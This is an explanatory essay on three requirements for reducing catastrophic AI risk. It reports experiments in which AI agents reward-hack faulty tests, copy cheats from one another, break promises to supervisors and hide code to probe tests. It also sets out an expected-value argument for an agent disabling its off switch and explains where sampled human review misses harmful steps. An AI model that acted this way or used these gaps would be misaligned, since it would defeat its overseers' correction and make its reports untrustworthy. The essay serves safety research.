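# Control, Justified Confidence and Global Coordination: Three Requirements for Reducing Catastrophic Risk from AI

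## Where the three requirements come from

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, mass death, or harm on a similar scale. In December 2019 David Krueger, then a doctoral student in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, listed three things he thought were needed to reduce the risk of extinction. People would have to know how to build safe systems (the control problem) and know that they know (justified confidence). Someone would also have to keep people from building unsafe systems (global coordination).

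### Which risk the list is about

Scholars of extreme risk usually distinguish existential risks from a wider class of global catastrophes. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, explain the difference using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's measures of scope (how many people a disaster affects) and severity (how badly it harms them). An existential risk is extreme in both, while a global catastrophe can be just as severe but affect fewer people, or affect just as many people less severely. For example, nuclear war could kill on an unprecedented scale, but experts think it fairly unlikely to end the species.

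Current usage often treats catastrophic and existential risks as one category. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose many contributors include people from Baidu, Huawei and the University of Cambridge, has a single entry for "catastrophic and existential risks". The entry covers widespread harms that are hard to reverse and could threaten humanity's long-term survival, and it lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems first among their sources. The document also acknowledges that nobody yet understands well what conditions would trigger such harms.

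AI risks can also be classified by how the harm comes about. Until 2019 most analysts sorted them into misuse, where a person uses AI to do wrong (a faked video, a drone turned into a bomb), and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, where a technology can change people's incentives so that even competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the First World War, although the trains ran as their designers intended.

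The other example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars. The crash was an accident, but career and market pressures contributed to the decision to switch off the brake.

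Krueger introduced his audience to all three kinds, then said the scenario that worried him was AI getting out of control and killing everyone. He left misuse aside because many or most machine learning researchers already took it seriously. This choice affects how to read his list, since an AI system that faithfully obeyed a murderer would pose no control problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, classifies the same scenario under "malfunctions". It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its other two categories are malicious use and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy, and they overlap with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk. Both categories include worker displacement, for example.

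Krueger came to think that classifying the scenario as an accident was a mistake. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that the large majority of extinction risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He argued that "misuse" is misleading because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that "accident" understates the responsibility of the many people who will accept a little extinction risk for a large personal benefit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or firm did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

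This dispute is partly about the connotations of the word "accident", but the rest of it bears directly on the 2019 list. A catastrophe can be an accident, in the sense that the people who switched the system on did not want it, and still be caused mainly by competitive pressure. Krueger's first two areas concern the machine and what people know about it, and his third concerns what people do under that pressure.

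### The outline of December 2019

Krueger's *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk* (2019) outlines a session he hosted at an unconference, an informal meeting whose participants supply the programme. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, by which Krueger meant human extinction.) He estimated that he had already spent 100 to 400 hours discussing the subject with machine learning researchers. He thought that those who rejected the idea did so mostly through some combination of misunderstanding the key claims (believing, for instance, that the case depends on AI arriving soon or improving very suddenly), not knowing the arguments, and starting from a different philosophy, such as one that gives little weight to probabilities and expected value. So he looked for a few claims modest enough to defend in conversation, and said almost nothing about his own estimate of the danger.

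His first claim was that developing advanced AI raises the risk of human extinction by a non-trivial amount, "e.g. 1%". For this he named three reasons without spelling them out: Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target), instrumental goals (subgoals that help with almost any aim) and trade-offs between safety and performance. His second claim was that mitigating the risk requires progress in three areas, which he worded as follows:

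- Control problem: "knowing how to build safe systems"
- Justified confidence: "knowing that we know how to build safe systems"
- Global coordination: "preventing people from building unsafe systems"

The third claim was that reducing the risk looks like an ethical priority because the work would have a high impact, few people do it, and it is hard but feasible.

About 30 people had expressed interest in the session, but only three came. Because the group was so small, Krueger drew only tentative lessons from it. The first claim had the least support, and one obstacle was that he could not offer a concrete scenario that his listeners found highly plausible. The phrase "ethical priority" alarmed people until he explained that he meant it in the same sense that someone might apply it to fighting climate change.

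Krueger recorded no objection to the second claim, but this is weak evidence for it, because anyone who doubts that the risk exists has no reason to argue about what would reduce it. Krueger also gave his audience little to argue with. The post spends one line on each of the three areas and does not explain why each is necessary, why they are separate or why there is not a fourth. He later added a note admitting that he had not distinguished clearly enough between claims and arguments. The reasons for thinking each area is hard, or even necessary, have to come from other work.

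Readers online also questioned the first claim. One called the figure of 1% meaningless, arguing that even well-calibrated forecasters probably cannot tell 1% from 0.1%. Krueger replied that he had meant more than 1%, and had given a number only because people interpret "non-trivial" so differently. Shah, who wrote a digest of research called the Alignment Newsletter, summarized the post in three sentences, one per claim, and repeated the second almost word for word. He thought the post made a nice, concise case. He also thought most of the work lay in breaking the first claim into smaller ones, because that was where people usually got stuck.

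Another commenter proposed a different way of cutting up the whole case:

1. It is scientifically possible to build AI that beats humanity at choosing actions that achieve a goal in the real world.
2. It would be very bad if such an AI pursued a goal that did not benefit humans, so several open problems need solving before anyone safely turns one on.
3. Researchers already know enough to do useful work on most of those problems.
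4. One would expect too little of that work to happen, since it is a public good with low immediate profit, and too little does happen.

This version opens more carefully, replacing a bare probability with two propositions that a sceptic can challenge separately. One reader soon did so, suggesting that other superintelligent AIs might be working in humanity's favour. But its remedy is research on giving AI beneficial goals, with no step for checking whether the research succeeded and no requirement that developers stop if they haven't done it. Krueger answered that the proposal seemed intended to win respect and recruits for safety work, while he wanted researchers to engage with the problem and understand how safety people think. He may be right, but the more lasting difference is that his version makes checking and stopping separate tasks.

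Support for the first claim grew afterwards. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that extinction risk had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it. He also said he had initiated the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement supports something close to Krueger's first and third claims. It does not address the second, on what mitigation would consist of, so people who disagree completely about that could all sign it.

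### The phrase "control problem"

"Control problem" has the longest history of Krueger's three labels. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would design still better machines. He added that it would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute in 2000 to build what he called Friendly AI, and then to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

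Bostrom's book made "the control problem" a standard name. He defined it as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do", where a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many domains. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book's ninth chapter, divides this into the old problem of getting an employee to carry out a sponsor's wishes and the new problem of getting an AI to carry out a developer's wishes.

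Krueger's first area corresponds to the second half but differs from Bostrom's version in two ways. Krueger wrote of "safe systems" without specifying how intelligent a system must be for the problem to arise. He also described knowledge of how to build something, whereas Bostrom described a task. The sponsor's half has no obvious place on Krueger's list. It concerns whether people can trust those who build the AI, so it is closer to coordination than to engineering.

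Other related terms have since come into use. Many researchers now say "alignment", meaning the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. "AI control" now refers to a newer research programme on ways to manage systems that may be misaligned. Krueger's use of "the control problem" is broader than that programme and includes any technical route to AI that does not act catastrophically against its developers' intentions.

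Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepted that nobody had solved the problem but held that it is rational to expect a solution. He compared it to making longer-lasting car batteries, which engineers can expect to do by carrying on as they are, and contrasted it with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. His main reason was that machines would acquire agency, the ability to form plans and act on them, only gradually. In 2011, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson could give "Christchurch" as an answer but could not have planned a trip there. Agar saw no case for delay because he expected progress in AI to bring the solution.

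The gap in agency has since narrowed a great deal. The World Internet Conference defines an AI agent as a system that plans and executes multi-step tasks with relatively little human intervention. Agar's argument, even if correct, covers only the first of Krueger's areas. If ordinary progress does produce a solution, developers still have to hold back until it arrives, and someone still has to distinguish it from a method that only appears to work. When a disappointing battery strands a driver, the maker learns from the complaint, but after a failure to control a superintelligence there might be nobody able to learn from it.

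Bostrom had by then paired control with a second problem, governance. His slides for a January 2017 talk, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom, 2017), list three things people could do to make a good outcome more likely: solve intelligence, solve scalable control, and solve the AI governance problem. He also showed how control and governance interact. The more openly developers share their work, the smaller the leader's head start, from perhaps a couple of years under secrecy to nothing under complete openness. If making a finished AI safe takes significant extra work, a leader with no head start has no time to do it. The nearest thing to confidence in the slides is "interpretability and explanation", one of eleven technical research topics, which Krueger's list gives the same rank as control and governance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later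 arrived at a similar three-way division, into safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint.

### A bridge, its inspection and a rule

A bridge illustrates the difference between the three requirements. Whether it can carry a loaded lorry depends on its steel and concrete, whatever anyone believes. An engineer who has tested the welds has good reason to believe it can, but a mayor who judges by its appearance does not, even if the mayor is right. A rule that closes every uninspected bridge then makes the engineer's findings binding on all drivers.

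Each of these can be missing while the others are in place. A bridge that nobody has inspected may be sound by luck, but a prudent town would still keep it shut. A cracked bridge certified as safe is probably worse than one with no certificate, because drivers will take heavier loads across it. This is false assurance, the belief that something is safe when it is not. A town with excellent inspectors but no power to close a road can do little to stop lorries from crossing an unsafe bridge.

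Krueger later called the second requirement, justified confidence, "the assurance problem". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he described it as the question of whether developers can tell that they have succeeded, and said it might be much harder than alignment itself. Developers train an AI system by trial and error rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so it is hard to find out afterwards what its goals are. Krueger compared this to training a dog with treats. He argued that when a company calls its model aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to the company's own staff.

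His 2019 wording, "knowing that we know how", was slightly different. It describes confidence in a method, like trust in a bridge-building manual. Here justified confidence means well-founded belief, strong enough for the stakes, that a given system is safe, like an inspector's confidence in one particular bridge. A trustworthy manual would help a great deal, but builders can depart from it.

The comparison with bridges fails in two ways, and both make the third requirement harder to meet for AI. First, a town's closure rule protects the town even if the next valley has no rule, because a collapse kills only the people on or near the bridge. An AI system that escaped human control could harm people everywhere, so one developer not bound by the rule might be enough to cause that harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no overarching authority exists to impose a rule on states. Second, an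 unfinished bridge endangers few people besides its builders, so the town can wait until opening day to decide. A sufficiently capable AI system might escape while its developer was still testing it, and a rule about release would then come too late. Krueger's phrase, "preventing people from building unsafe systems", covers this earlier stage.

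## Why highly capable AI is argued to be hard to control

Krueger gives three reasons to expect danger from advanced AI, each a different obstacle to control. Because of Goodhart's law, a system trained on a score can learn to score well while doing the intended job poorly. Instrumental goals may give a system reason to resist correction. Finally, the obvious precautions make a system slower or less useful, so people are tempted to skip them.

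### Goodhart's law

Developers cannot directly measure most of what they want from an AI system, so they train it to score well on a measurable substitute. For example, a developer who wants reliable software may score programs by whether they pass a set of tests. Goodhart's law predicts that the score will become a worse guide to what developers want once they start selecting for it.

Write V for a candidate's true value, E for the measurement error and U for the score, so that U = V + E. Suppose that V and E are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Now pick a candidate that scored 3. It may be an excellent candidate or a middling one that got lucky. Since V and E have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of the score:

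expected V = U × variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of E) = 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5

The candidate is probably about half as good as its score suggests, but still well above the average of 0. A candidate scoring 6 would have an expected true value of 3, so higher scorers are still better on average. A noisier score weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. If the error had variance 9, a score of 3 would imply an expected true value of 0.3.

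That fairly reassuring result depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution, in which extreme errors practically never happen. Suppose the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, which has a similar hump in the middle but tails that thin out so slowly that it has no finite variance. About three Cauchy errors in a hundred exceed 10, while fewer than one candidate in a billion trillion has a true value above 10, so a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a large error. The expected true value is roughly 0.7 at a score of 3, 0.2 at a score of 10 and 0.02 at a score of 100. Past a certain point, searching harder turns up worse candidates, and in the limit it does no better than picking one at random.

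An AI system that rewrites the tests can get full marks for a worthless program, which is the largest error the scoring allows. The calculation leaves out two complications with opposite effects. Developers can inspect suspiciously high scores and repair the scoring, which makes very large errors less common. But a more capable system is better at finding flaws in the scoring, so the errors do not stay independent of the search.

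### A test that only a cheat can pass

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested an extreme case by giving AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. An agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, report the faulty test, or write code to fit it, which the instructions forbade. Researchers call this last option reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Anyone who accepted only the programs with full marks would have accepted only reward-hacked programs.

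Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference came from a sentence telling the teams that any program would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when Vaid gave them that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when Vaid removed it from their instructions.

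Cheating also spread between agents. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected". Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty). That difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes.

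Vaid suggests that the record may act as permission or may just supply a method that works. Permission fits the effect of the one sentence about acceptance, and a charitable reader could add that the agents had received mixed messages about what their employer wanted. But permission does not explain why a third of the agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had just rejected. In that case the method seems to matter more, because every honest solution had failed and the cheat was the only passing code they could see.

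These results suggest that cheating is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater raised the share of cheats from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, two warnings from honest teammates stopped nearly all the cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. However, OpenAI has published cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, so the problem also occurs outside experiments designed to provoke it.

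### Learning to please the grader

An agent that cheats on a test may have learned a trick, or it may be pursuing a good grade as its goal. A developer can remove a trick by fixing the test, but an agent that works out what the grader rewards will look for another way to get a good grade. It will also behave just like an obedient agent whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (an organisation that tests AI systems for deception), call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs guide its behaviour. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers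 double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both the same coding tasks. If the choice of quotation marks changes between the copies to match the grader's preference, the model is following the grader rather than the leadership.

The swap is necessary because when the team's earlier documents described only one authority's taste, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style in a sincere effort to please users. Setting the grader's taste against another authority's rules out that explanation.

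They first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The team attribute this to weak training of that model. They may be right, but the result leaves some doubt about small gaps measured by this method.

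They then tested four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, saved at successive points in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. None of the four had received safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style habits, six pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law) and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose between the earliest version and the latest. Preferences changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and mixed on the other two.

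The team also tested honesty, since quotation marks are harmless. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. After reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version was already breaking promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the striking change is the drop to 9%. The model kept its word when it took honesty to be what the grader wanted, which suggests that its good behaviour could vanish just as easily.

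The o3 versions were unfinished, and safety training might have narrowed the gap in models that people use. But gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, also favoured the grader in one of the style tests, by 33 percentage points on average. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, showed a gap of only 2 points. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of these two models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, and the gaps rose to 86 and 15 points respectively. Rewarding a model for cheating evidently teaches it something more general than the particular cheat, though how much varies greatly between models.

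*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same trend. This was one person's course project, so it cannot show whether the o3 trend is specific to OpenAI's training or whether Olmo's training was too limited to produce it.

*Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy model, gives a mathematical argument for why the kind of training might matter. In the model, an AI attempts each task either by reasoning about the grader or by using a skill specific to that task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and practice improves it. Suppose there are a hundred games, each with its own winning trick. A player who learns the tricks practises each one in a single game, while a player who asks what the scorekeeper wants practises the same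 habit in all hundred. If that habit gives some advantage at the start and carries over between games about as well as the tricks do, it will become the dominant approach given enough variety of games, though the rarer it is at first, the more variety this requires.

The post warns against taking the model's details seriously. For example, the model assumes that getting better at the ordinary skill doesn't help the player who thinks about the grader, which is probably false. One commenter objected that it also assumes learning takes no effort. If pleasing the grader still requires knowing how to do the task, the extra reasoning might not be worth the effort. The exercise does provide a list of quantities that researchers could try to measure.

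Researchers have begun to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to describe these pressures, and tests it on several training set-ups. The aim is to help developers identify and remove the pressure that is spreading a bad trait, because punishing the trait when it shows may only teach a system to hide it.

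### Instrumental goals

Krueger's second reason is that very different goals can call for the same intermediate steps. Training may leave a system with an unintended goal that is harmless in itself, as many odd goals are, but money, computing power and influence help with almost any large project. A system also cannot finish its work if people switch it off, and it will no longer pursue its old goals if people rewrite them. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing for the sake of something else.

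An agent that cares only about finishing a job can have a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no fear of death. Suppose it expects a 10% chance that its operators will shut it down before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 90% chance of finishing. If it disables the switch and fails only when the operators catch it, disabling the switch is the better plan whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. This is true whether the agent is developing a vaccine or selling snacks.

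The calculation also shows where the argument can fail. Good monitoring raises the chance of getting caught, and a weak agent that would lose everything if caught does better by cooperating. This applies less to highly capable agents, which would be harder to catch. An agent might also value being open to correction, and the calculation omits this reason not to disable the switch. An agent whose task ends this afternoon has no use for influence next year. The argument also assumes that the system pursues a stable goal and plans ahead for it, which even a system that is very good at answering questions may not do.

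So a lot depends on whether developers will train systems that plan and pursue goals over long periods. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests that they will, because reinforcement learning rewards outcomes and so strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. In capable models, it adds, such reasoning tends to arrive at subgoals like acquiring resources and self-preservation.

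Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, developed the point in late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. His example is an AI chief executive. Companies would pay a great deal for a system that can run a business for years, and training one means rewarding it for gaining money and influence. He thinks enough training of this kind would probably produce a coherent agent with long-term goals of its own. Most such agents would want to appear aligned so that nobody changes their goals before release. Once an agent behaves perfectly for that reason, there is no bad behaviour to penalise, so rewarding good behaviour no longer corrects its goals.

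Hubinger presents his argument as a forecast. He thought developers had not yet done much training on long-term tasks in the real world, so the danger had hardly had a chance to appear. He pointed to Vending-Bench, which tests how well a model runs a small business, as a sign of where training was heading. In the experiments on cheating and reward-seeking, agents broke rules to finish a coding task, but none needed to gather resources or escape shutdown to do so. These experiments support the claim that training can produce the wrong goal, but they are much weaker evidence about what a system with a wrong goal would do given years and a budget.

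### What precautions cost

Krueger illustrated his third reason with two approaches to safety, capability control and motivation control. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by denying it internet access or requiring a person to approve its actions. Motivation control shapes what it is trying to do. Developers could let a system work freely if they could rely on its motives. Because they cannot yet rely on them, they have to restrict the system, which reduces what it can accomplish.

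Human review slows AI work by a larger factor as AI gets faster. Suppose an agent completes a job in 100 steps of one minute each, and a person takes five minutes to approve each step. The job takes 100 minutes without review and 600 with it, or six times as long. If a new model works ten times as fast, the job takes 10 minutes without review and 510 with it, or 51 times as long. Review therefore removes nearly all of the benefit of the faster model.

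Checking only one step in twenty cuts the reviewed job to 35 minutes. But if the reviewer picks steps at random, any single harmful step has a 95% chance of going ahead unseen. Picking the steps that look riskiest works better, provided that the risky steps can be recognised by how they look. The five-minute figure is also optimistic for very capable systems, because people take longer to check work they could not have done themselves, and at some point they cannot check it at all.

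Limits on autonomy have a different drawback. An agent without permission to install software or spend money has to stop and wait for help whenever a task requires either, and it cannot do some tasks at all. Both of the experiments on rule-breaking relied on a small version of this trade-off. An agent in Vaid's study that obeyed the rules failed the test, and a version of o3 that kept its promise could not complete the task. Researchers set up these conflicts on purpose, but ordinary work produces them too. Any employer who measures agents by finished tasks will reward those that work around restrictions.

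Safety and performance do not always conflict. Customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its test results, so making it more honest also improves the product. The conflict is sharper when customers never notice a failure or when it harms somebody else, and competitive pressure then pushes developers towards the faster option. Using AI systems as reviewers can reduce the delay, since they can keep up with the agents they check. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment caught almost every cheat, but it was less successful at preventing further cheating because the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it.

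### How hard is alignment?

Krueger gives reasons why control might be hard, but none of them shows how hard it is in practice. Some researchers have looked at the AI systems of the past few years and concluded that the worst fears were misplaced.

In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, said he quit his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. He thinks current methods will be enough, partly because systems now start by learning from vast amounts of human writing, which gives them a fairly good grasp of human values. In 2019, researchers worried about systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself and had no obvious way to acquire such values. He also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it. He expects no single new model to gain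 a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive and improve gradually.

According to Transformer, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found current models more aligned than he expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. The drop is notable because he had taken the danger so seriously, but it is one person's judgement, and a 5–8% chance of extinction is still terrible.

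The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a more mixed assessment of early 2026 in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thought models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, by several measures, including how well they followed their developers' specifications. He said perhaps the most important good news was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use them to monitor one another. But he also thought alignment was improving too slowly to match the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and reward hacking remained unsolved.

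OpenAI's published results support the same conclusion. Its models improved substantially on its measures of beneficial traits from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI also found that adding a small share of training on such traits to an otherwise standard mixture improved alignment more broadly. Other research had shown bad behaviour spreading from one narrow task to many others, and here good behaviour appeared to spread too. However, a reward-seeking model would also do well on alignment tests if it could tell what the graders wanted.

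Other evidence fits less well with steady improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests.

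Hubinger accepts much of the hopeful case. He considers most current language models pretty well aligned, and thinks developers can train away bad behaviour if they can easily detect it. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that the initial training on human text would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment, and by late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%. But he argues that developers have so far solved only the easy problems, and that the hard ones come when systems do things too complicated for people to check or become good at hiding bad intentions.

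He expects misbehaviour to become harder to detect for two reasons. More capable systems are better at hiding it, and training may also change which character a model adopts. A weak model that misbehaves often acts like a villain from fiction and tries something crude, such as blackmail, which is easy to spot. A much stronger model might imitate what it thinks a real superintelligence would do, and training would favour that character because it performs better. The character could be an aligned superintelligence, but a misaligned one would perform just as well and be far harder to recognise than the fictional villain.

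Other researchers share at least part of this concern. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. He also thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort, and has written that international coordination and serious investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

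Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. One of his worries, similar to Goodhart's law, is that training rewards systems for what people can measure, which may come to differ from what people want.

Part of the disagreement is about whether AI has already outgrown human supervision. Barak wrote that AI had arguably passed the point where supervision alone could keep it safe, and that alignment had kept improving anyway. If so, alignment methods have worked in at least the early part of the hard case, where human supervision isn't enough. Hubinger, writing within months of Barak, thought people could still understand what models were doing by reading their transcripts, so the hard case had not begun. The question is partly one of degree, since a person may be able to check any one transcript but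 not a million.

### What each side should expect to see

Both sides can explain the models of 2026 reasonably well, but their predictions differ. If Garriga-Alonso is right, the gap that Højmark and colleagues measured should shrink once models receive safety training, and stay small as developers add more reinforcement learning. Hubinger and Christiano have more reason to expect the gap to survive safety training and grow with each generation. Researchers could test this on finished models now, and a clear result either way ought to change people's views.

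Another test is to train models on long-term tasks. Hubinger wants researchers to deliberately produce the feared problem in small models by training them to run businesses over long periods, then study the results. If he is right, these models should start to seek resources and resist being changed, even in unrelated settings, and should become more careful about being observed. A more optimistic researcher would expect any such habits to appear mainly in tasks similar to those that rewarded them, and would expect ordinary corrective training to remove them.

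The two sides also make different predictions about failures as AI systems surpass human ability. If learning from mistakes keeps working, developers should keep finding problems while they are small, and AI monitors should catch roughly the same problems as careful human investigators. The pessimists expect monitors to report good behaviour even when tools that examine a model's internal workings reveal problems. A widening gap between the monitors' reports and the tools' findings would be strong evidence for the pessimists' view, but only if the tools were good enough to detect it.

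A fall in misbehaviour on ordinary tests would do little to settle whether capable models have good goals, because optimistic and pessimistic researchers both predict it. The optimists expect models to become better behaved, while the pessimists expect a capable model with bad goals to behave well whenever it thinks someone is checking.

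## Why passing tests does not show that a system is safe

Good test results are reason enough to release most products, but they are much weaker evidence that a product will never cause a catastrophe. This would be true even if no AI system ever tried to deceive anyone, because the failures that matter most may be too rare to turn up in testing.

### Failures too rare to find

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. A developer tries it on n tasks, picked at random from those it will meet in use, and each result is independent of the others. The system passes any one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline case is

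(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who runs 300 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

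Even a failure rate of one in a million may be far too high for a popular system, since it means about a thousand failures in every billion requests. If a single failure of some kind would be a catastrophe, the developer will want only a small chance, say 5%, of any such failure in those billion requests. The failure rate then has to be below about 5 in 100 billion, which takes 60 billion tests without a failure to establish. To meet this standard, a developer needs about 60 times as many tests as there will be uses, however many uses that is.

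A Bayesian calculation also gives little reassurance. Someone who starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and then sees a system pass n tests in a row, should give it about a 50% chance of passing all of the next n tests and about a 0.1% chance of passing all of the next 1,000 × n. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the system could be far more confident, but mostly because of those reasons.

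Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that passing tests does not show that flight software is safe in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 34 years.

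Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers cannot avoid extensive testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, and did so independently, two of them would fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and measuring how often this happens takes about as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid. The same doubt applies to plans for using AI models to monitor one another, since models that learned from similar data may miss the same problems.

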